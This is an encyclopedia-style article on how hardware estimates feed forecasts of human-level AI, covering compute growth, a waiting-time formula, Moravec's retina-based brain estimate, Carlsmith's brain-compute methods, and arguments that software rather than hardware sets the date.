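# Hardware limits in forecasts of human-level AI

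## What a hardware limit means in a forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Many of them start from hardware because the falling price of computers has been recorded since the 1940s, while no one can measure how far off a missing idea is. Forecasters disagree about how much they can learn from this record. Some treat available computing power as what determines the date. Others think that the hardware requirement is modest or already met, and that missing software determines the date. Still others expect chips, electricity or money to run short first.

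### Four claims under one name

The phrase "hardware limit" covers four claims that are easy to run together:

1. Requirement: human-level AI needs a certain amount of computation.
2. Growth: the computation that developers can use increases at a certain rate.
3. Supply: a shortage of chips, electricity or money will cap that increase.
4. Physics: physical law caps what a chip can do, whatever anyone pays for it.

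A person can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. Someone who thinks a desktop computer could run a human-level mind may also believe that chips will stop improving in ten years, but the end of chip progress would then not affect the date. A forecaster can calculate a date from a requirement and a growth rate. A cap, whether from supply or physics, matters only if developers hit it before they reach the requirement.

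The evidence also differs. Sales figures can establish a growth rate, but the hardware requirement for human-level AI stays a guess until someone builds it, and even then the builder will have shown only that some amount was enough. Supply shortages tend to ease with time and money. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Time and money cannot change physical law. Some engineering problems belong to neither class, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately from cost. As models and clusters grow, moving data between memory and processor, or between chips, can take longer than the arithmetic itself, so even a buyer with unlimited money would get less and less out of each extra chip.

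### Compute and its uses

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Joe Carlsmith defines as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. His definition appears in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. FLOP measures total operations, and FLOP/s measures operations per second. Carlsmith's example of a chip, Nvidia's V100, cost about $10,000 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. One V100 at full speed would take about 32,000 years to perform that many operations, and 100,000 of them would take about four months.

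Developers use compute in three ways. In training, they adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model. In experiments, they try out ideas, mostly at smaller scale, to learn what is worth training. Forecasters have to distinguish these uses because hardware that can run a system may be far too weak to train it. Training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, for example, played about five million games in training. Forecasters therefore usually state the requirement for running a system in FLOP/s and the requirement for training one in FLOP.

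AI companies spend more on experiments than the usual talk of "training runs" suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final runs behind its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. These are shares of dollars. The final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, a forecast based only on when someone can afford the final run leaves out most of the cost of learning how to do it. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Inference has become a way of improving results too, since a model often gives a better answer when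 it uses more compute.

### Where the growth comes from

Price-performance is how much computation a dollar buys. Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computation each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. But growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The rate looks similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an increase of just under 50% a year.

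Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often cite it for such trends as if it were about speed or price. More transistors make a faster chip possible but don't guarantee one. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of general-purpose processors, whose speed kept up with the transistor count until about 2005 and then fell behind. AI developers got around that slowdown by moving to graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple operations in parallel.

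FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of a chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, but memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, speed grows by a factor of about 130 in a decade, while memory size and bandwidth each grow by a factor of about 8. A forecaster who counts only FLOP/s will overrate the newer chip on work that has to wait for memory.

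Recent growth in training compute has come more from higher spending than from better chips. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in four and a half years. Many forecasts therefore extrapolate a trend that largely reflects how much investors have been willing to pay. The growth has also been uneven. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected the company to return to the trend, perhaps only briefly.

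Developers also get more out of the same chips through algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets them reach the same result with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure it: the fall in compute needed for a fixed level of capability, and the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. Hardware forecasts mostly need the first measure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites estimates of it ranging from a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

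Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better methods. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They also cite an estimate of 6 for better methods. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly factor to 22.5, and after five years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 32.

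Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. If that is right, part of what looks like steady progress from new ideas is a result of growing compute, and a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include a related link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with experimental compute driving the search for better methods.

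### The waiting-time formula

Most hardware forecasts come down to one calculation. Let A be the compute available now, R the compute required, and g the factor by which available compute grows each year. After t years developers have A × g^t. Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives

years to wait = log(R / A) / log(g).

Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI required a training run a thousand times larger than today's largest, using today's methods. The wait for a run of that size depends on which of the three factors from Genewein and colleagues one expects to continue. The last column repeats the calculation for a run a million times larger than today's largest.

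| What keeps growing | Yearly factor | Wait if 1,000 times today's compute is needed | Wait if 1,000,000 times is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve; spending and methods stand still | 1.5 | 17 years | 34 years |
| Chips and spending grow; methods stand still | 3.75 | 5.2 years | 10.5 years |
| Chips, spending and methods all grow | 11.25 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |

Because of the logarithm, an error in the requirement shifts the forecast date in proportion to the error's orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each order of magnitude shifts it much further when growth is slow. A thousandfold error shifts the date by 17 years in the top row and by less than three in the bottom row. Forecasters who expect a slowdown therefore need a more precise estimate of the requirement than those who expect fast growth.

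AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated when hardware would match a human brain's computation at a human's cost. It put the requirement between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, 2017 hardware between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10, and the yearly growth factor between 1.16 and 1.78. This gave a wait of −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means the date had already passed. Both ends of that range use the slowest growth factor. With the fastest, and the other inputs unchanged, the range is −3.5 to 10.5 years.

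The formula treats g as constant, but caps on supply or on chips can lower it. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods stand still, the earlier thousandfold requirement takes 4.3 years to meet. If shortages cut growth to 1.5-fold a year after the first three years, compute will have grown 125-fold by then, and the remaining factor of eight will take another 5.1 years. The total wait nearly doubles, to 8.1 years. If growth stopped altogether at 125-fold, compute would never reach the requirement, and only better methods could close the gap. Growth rates do change in this way. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

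### Necessary and sufficient hardware

The formula gives the date when compute reaches a threshold. If reaching the threshold is necessary for human-level AI, that is the earliest date human-level AI could arrive. If reaching it is sufficient, human-level AI follows soon after, so the date is close to the latest it could arrive. The formula gives the arrival date itself only if the threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

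Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, described a range of views about what happens once a large project can afford as much computation as a brain performs. At one extreme, the brain uses simple algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI arrives "then and there". At the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no affordable amount of hardware could replace, and the threshold is "basically irrelevant". She expected the truth to lie somewhere in between. Her framing suggests that if we could be sure hardware had passed the threshold without human-level AI arriving, we could rule out the first extreme and begin to doubt the views close to it.

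Issawiki, a personal wiki with notes on AI forecasting, proposes running that test on animals. The test would check whether dog-level AI followed once as much computation as a dog's brain performs became cheap, and how long it took. But it is hard to judge which animal a program's intelligence matches. The wiki quotes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who noticed that different writers had dated "insect-level intelligence" to the 1970s, to around 1990 and to recent years. At least one of them had inferred the intelligence from the computing power, which assumes what the test is supposed to establish.

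The word "sufficient" also has a weaker sense, and much of the dispute depends on it. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does given the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one other. If that bridge took 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a bridge of that kind. The minimum may be lower, but you don't know by how much, and you still don't know how to build a bridge. Hardware can be sufficient in this sense for decades without anyone being close to human-level AI. Forecasters call it a hardware overhang when the machines exist and only the software is missing.

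A threshold for training compute comes closer to the stronger sense. Training turns computation and data into software that no one would know how to write by hand, so the compute needed for training already reflects some of the difficulty of finding that software. How much it reflects is debatable. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model is the best-known attempt to estimate a date from such a threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) objects that the step from brain-equivalent compute to human-level AI "is assumed rather than demonstrated". Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and its authors checked it.

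Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given result, so a compute threshold stated as a necessary condition holds only for the methods of a particular year. Someone who says that human-level AI needs 10^30 FLOP must either add "with the methods of 2026" or claim that no better method could do it with less, which is much harder to defend. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

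### What counts as human-level

Forecasters also predict different milestones. Some forecast when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive, which often means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Others forecast transformative AI, which would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or an automated coder, which would take over only programming. The choice of milestone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 but put the "full automation of labor" at 2116. The two phrases sound similar enough that much of the 69-year gap probably comes from wording, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the survey's framing effects.

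Some of the difference is real, though, and it changes the requirement in the waiting-time formula. A definition that one working system in a laboratory can satisfy requires enough compute to train that system and run it once, while one that involves replacing workers across the economy requires enough inference compute to run millions of copies. The cost allowed for the machine also changes the requirement. Grace let a human-equivalent machine cost $1 million, where an earlier forecast had required it to cost $1,000. At the rate she assumed, tenfold every four years, this thousandfold increase brought the date forward by about twelve years without changing what the machine could do.

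## Moravec's forecast and the brain as proof of feasibility

The human brain is the only known system that does human-level intellectual work, so forecasters usually start with it when estimating how much hardware human-level AI would need. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early attempt. He estimated how much computation a brain performs, then predicted when a computer that powerful would be cheap. His forecast rests on a more general argument that involves no numbers, and people can accept that argument while rejecting his dates.

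### The argument from the brain's existence

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Human brains produce human intelligence.
2. A brain is a physical system with a finite number of parts that signal at a finite rate, and it runs on about 20 watts.
3. A powerful enough computer can reproduce whatever those parts contribute to intelligent behavior.
4. Therefore some finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence.
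5. Since a brain does the job in 1,500 cubic centimeters, it is physically possible to build hardware that does it too.

Readers are most likely to dispute premise 3. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, accepts it at the outset. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumes that quantum effects inside neurons play no part in thinking, contrary to a suggestion by Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose. If Hameroff and Penrose were right, an ordinary computer might need far more operations than a count of neurons and signals would indicate. Some machine could still do what the brain does, because the brain would still be a physical object, but the chip industry might not know how to make it.

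If all three premises are true, human-level intelligence doesn't need more hardware than anyone could ever assemble. The premises don't give a date, because the waiting-time formula needs a value for R and they show only that R is finite, which is true of both 10^15 and 10^40 FLOP/s. The brain's 20 watts don't show that silicon can be as efficient, but a computer that draws megawatts would also satisfy the argument.

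The premises don't include a method for building AI either, and Moravec looked to biology for help with that too. In a reply to critics in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he argued that a feasible amount of trial and error could produce AI, because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments". A laboratory running a million experiments a second would need about 32,000 years to run that many, so his argument depends on his further claim that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

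### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a number on the requirement, Moravec looked for a piece of the brain whose work computers could already do. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programs for robot vision perform similar operations. The calculation goes like this:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each reports on edges and motion in one patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and it processes about ten images a second.
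2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection.
3. Matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second. Moravec writes this as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the estimate is too coarse for the difference to matter.

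Most of the uncertainty comes from step 4. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimeters and the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of 0.015 cubic centimeters. The choice to scale by volume matters more than the retina's exact size. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

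Anders Sandberg, one of the commentators on the 1998 paper, preferred to compare the brain and retina by number of neurons. He put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina and wrote that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But his ratios imply a lower requirement than Moravec's, of 10^12 to 10^13. His separate estimate, based on signals between columns of cells in the cortex, was higher than Moravec's, at 10^16. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, so he expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume. He agreed that the retina is atypical but could not say whether it does more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

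Moravec also offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions per position. Its chess performance was therefore equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If the brain estimate had been 10^13 or 10^15 instructions a second, a third or a three-hundredth, respectively, might have seemed plausible too. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, takes chess as a sign that engineers can sometimes program a task more efficiently than evolution did, in which case human-level AI might need much less hardware than a brain.

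Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second also depends on very efficient software. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He assumed that programs would instead imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole. Bostrom pointed out that researchers might learn to write such programs only after building a human-equivalent AI by a less efficient route. In that case, the first human-level system would need more hardware than Moravec allowed.

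### From a requirement to a date

Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of 10^14 instructions per second and that their successors would pass it in about a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people could be hired for less. He wrote that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

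In 1990, by his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes 26.6 doublings, and the date depends on how long each one lasts. Moravec reported three different doubling times for three different periods:

| Doubling time | Period in which Moravec observed it | Wait from 1990 | Year when $1,000 buys 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | From the war to about 1980 | 53 years | 2043 |
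| 18 months | 1980s | 40 years | 2030 |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 27 years | 2017 |

Moravec's own forecast was the 2020s, with the hardware in home computers "before 2030". This was moderate given his data, since he also thought the pace might quicken further.

Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow hardware, based on the history of AI research. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold, but AI programs kept running on machines of about 1 MIPS because research budgets shrank as computers got cheaper. After 1990 the power available to an individual AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs began to recognize speech and drive vehicles across the country. Moravec concluded that the earlier programs had stalled for lack of computing power.

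He did not claim that human-level AI would arrive with the $1,000 machine. In the 1998 paper he pictured computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) sketched a similar schedule, in which robots would have most human abilities between 2030 and 2040 and could replace people in every essential task after 2050.

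Grace, who allowed $1 million for the machine, considers $1,000 too cautious for a mid-range estimate. Developers have since been willing to spend much more than Moravec assumed.

### Moravec's earlier figures and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec had been forecasting since the 1970s, and his estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold with each new version. He based his first estimate, 10^12 operations a second, on a comparison of switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In an essay from that decade, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems and concluded that the gap could close in ten years. He later recalled having in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, costing a few billion dollars.

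*Mind Children* raised the figure to 10^13 and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 2004 Moravec remembered the second price as $10,000. Ten years after the book, he raised the figure again, to 10^14, but still expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030 because new data showed computing costs falling faster than he had thought.

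Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

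Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated a higher computing requirement than Moravec but expected it to be met sooner. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the requirement at 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he used 2 × 10^16 and a horizon of about twenty years. A list of his predictions in the German magazine Computerwoche includes computers able to simulate an entire human brain in 2025 and machine intelligence matching human intelligence "in range and subtlety" in 2030. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will do everything a person can.

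Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the reasoning from his 2005 book. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second and the world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing. A single year's purchases would then perform 10^26 calculations a second, as much as ten billion brains at 10^16 each. That is roughly one machine brain per living person, and another decade or so of growth leads to 2045. The magazine's list has $1,000 buying a thousand brains' worth by 2030, or 10^19 calculations a second, a hundred times the reconstruction's figure. At Kurzweil's growth rates, that difference shifts a date by only a few years.

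Kurzweil knew that software was the more controversial part, and he expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed this in 2011, mostly because he expected slower progress in brain science and AI, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The estimates so far run from 10^12 to 10^17. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about how well neuroscience could narrow this range, and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain. The ranges below come from his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

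| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina estimate, rescaled | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy cost of erasing information | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
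| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10^14 or less; 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on the estimates he finds most plausible, each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to determine when each of the 10^11 neurons fires gives the same range. He thinks that learning plausibly fits within this range too, and that the brain's other signaling mechanisms are too slow, imprecise or rare to add much.

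Much of the difference between Carlsmith's and Bostrom's estimates comes from the firing rate, which Bostrom assumed was 100 signals a second. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. But one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply 10^21 for the whole brain. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of that detail matters to what a person can do.

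Moravec used the functional method, which takes a part of the brain that computers can imitate and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling either figure up to the whole brain multiplies it by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

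For the visual cortex, he starts from an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture and processes ten pictures a second. His middle case assumes that human-level recognition takes 100 times as much computation and occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He describes these inputs as "very made-up".

The limit method starts from the brain's energy use of 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^19 if each erased as many bits as current digital multipliers do. If the brain cannot do more than such a computer, matching it takes fewer FLOP/s than these figures. But the brain may not work by anything like FLOPs, and in theory a computer can perform complicated calculations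 while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith therefore considers the bound likely but not certain to hold.

He gives two examples of the communication method but endorses neither. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared signals across synapses with a supercomputer speed test and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

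Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. These probabilities are his subjective judgments. He trained as a philosopher, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. Even so, his central estimate is only ten times Moravec's, and it comes mainly from a method that doesn't use the retina.

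### Running a brain-sized system and training one

In 2020 a V100 provided a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, at roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so by that measure one chip now exceeds his estimate. About 50 would reach the top of the mechanistic range, and 500,000 would reach the unlikely figure of 10^21.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, assigning one byte to each of 10^14 synapses, for a total of 100 terabytes. A B200 holds less than 0.2 terabytes, so it would take more than 500 of them to store a brain's worth of synapses, even though one could perform a brain's worth of operations.

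All of this concerns running a system that already exists. Training one can take far more computation, as Carlsmith illustrates with ResNet-152, an image-recognition program. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. If the same ratio held between training and one second of work for a system that uses 10^15 FLOP per second, training would take 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy a single V100 for about 300 years. This is only an illustration, because the choice of one second is arbitrary and nobody knows the true ratio for a human-level system.

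Moravec separated training from use in 1998. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of those in the robots, to do the training once and copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much the same way. But he gave a date only for the cheaper machines.

### What happened at the predicted dates

The hardware came more or less on schedule, except for Kurzweil's:

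| Forecast | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer by about 2008 | Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 by 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 in a supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17 by 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 by around 2020 | A V100 gave 10^13 for $1,000 |
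| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | Due about now |

The first outcome comes from Moravec's report of a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, the second comes from Bostrom's postscript to his paper, and the rest use Carlsmith's hardware figures. The dates for the two $1,000 thresholds are based on the price of the V100, which cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed 10^14 FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s. Moravec's threshold is ten times higher and Kurzweil's is a thousand times higher. If price-performance grows 1.5-fold a year, $1,000 reaches Moravec's threshold after 5.7 years, in 2026, and Kurzweil's after 17 years, in 2037. These dates are rough because they include only the price of the chip, not the rest of the computer.

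Human-level AI did not arrive when the supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005. Bostrom noted then that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, and in 2008 he reported that there had still been no major one. In the original paper, he had guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning principles well enough to copy them. By 2008 he thought there was a less than 50% chance that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would exist by 2033.

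It is harder to say whether Moravec's own forecast was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later used him as a cautionary example against Cotra's Bio Anchors, reads the 1988 book as forecasting human-level AI for around 2010, but the passage with that date is about the supercomputer. The dates Moravec gave in the 1990s for machines that match people are still in the future, as is Kurzweil's 2029.

The dates Moravec set for his nearer predictions about robots have passed, so those predictions provide a version of the animal test that Issawiki proposed. In 1991 he wrote that a billion operations a second would give a robot "approximately the brain power of a reptile". He expected robots at that level between 2000 and 2010, first in factories and eventually in some homes, where they would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. The computers were available on schedule. By 2004 the company Seegrid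 was building vehicles that steered by sight with about a billion operations a second on board, which Moravec by then compared to a guppy. But no general-purpose household robot followed in that decade, so affordable hardware was not enough, at least at this level.

### Why the hardware came without the intelligence

One explanation is that hardware alone was never enough, and researchers lacked the methods. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed the computers of the 1970s could already run a human-level AI, and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

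The economist Robin Hanson raised a subtler doubt in 1998. Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing speed limited them. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they believed a program's knowledge was the limit, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster chips to help as much there. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous accumulated knowledge. He also conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations a second overnight, which was his estimate of the brain's computing power. So even he did not think brain-level hardware would be enough without years of further work.

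Grace goes further and questions whether a single hardware threshold exists. Programs for the board game Go could reach the same strength with good software and 64 simulated games per move or with weak software and 1,024. If general intelligence allows similar trade-offs, the first human-level AI might use far more or far less hardware than a brain, and nothing special need happen when computer hardware matches the brain.

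The other explanation is that Moravec dated the hardware needed to run a human-level system, when training one takes far more computation. In 2005 Blue Gene/L was fast enough, on his estimate, to run such a system. It would have needed about 12,000 years to perform the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs now use. Even the 10^24 FLOP from the ResNet ratio would have taken it 120 years, against about a month for Fugaku in 2020. Moravec's factory computer, with 1,000 times the power of a robot's, would have performed 10^17 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed ten to fifteen years after they reached 10^14. Few of those machines were available to AI researchers, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten extra years for researchers to get access to comparable ones.

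Both explanations are probably partly true. Nobody in 2005 had the transformer, so a much larger computer would not by itself have produced today's language models. But developers find better methods partly by running experiments, so the lack of cheap computing power slowed that search too. If training compute was the obstacle, human-level AI should follow fairly soon once developers can afford enough of it, but if methods are the main obstacle, compute could keep growing without that result, as it did after 2005.

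A lack of training compute can be used to excuse any delay, unless supporters of this explanation say in advance how much would be enough. Moravec's factory computer, running for a year, would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs have passed thirty times that amount, and most forecasters still place human-level AI in the future.

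## The argument that software, not hardware, sets the date

Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow cheap hardware. Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, who had commented on Moravec's retina estimate in 1998, asked what would happen if the software took much longer. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument that Moravec and others had made in various forms:

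1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so within several decades more processing power than the human brain's will be cheap.
2. Once it is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a joint conference talk, gives a version of the argument in which cheap hardware arrives by about 2040, human-level AI follows within another 30 years, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, happens by 2070. Sandberg found the hardware forecast plausible. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program human-level AI on it.

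The date depends heavily on how long software lags behind hardware. If $1,000 buys Moravec's 10^14 operations a second in about 2026, a 20-year lag puts human-level AI in 2046 and a 30-year lag puts it in 2056. Nobody has measured the lag, and nothing in the hardware record rules out a lag of 100 years.

### Why the software might come late

Shulman and Sandberg found only a weak link in many fields between better hardware and better AI performance. Hardware had brought large gains in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often brought larger ones. By Sandberg's figures, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

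They attribute this to serial bottlenecks in AI research, which are steps that researchers have to take one after another. Important ideas are rare, and each experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its result. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. If so, progress would be slow and irregular, and more money or chips wouldn't speed it up much.

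A date set by software would also be hard to predict. Suppose human-level AI needs five more insights, each building on the one before, and each takes ten years on average. The expected wait is 50 years, but if insights come at random, waits of 28 or 72 years would not be unusual. A forecaster would also have to know how many insights were needed.

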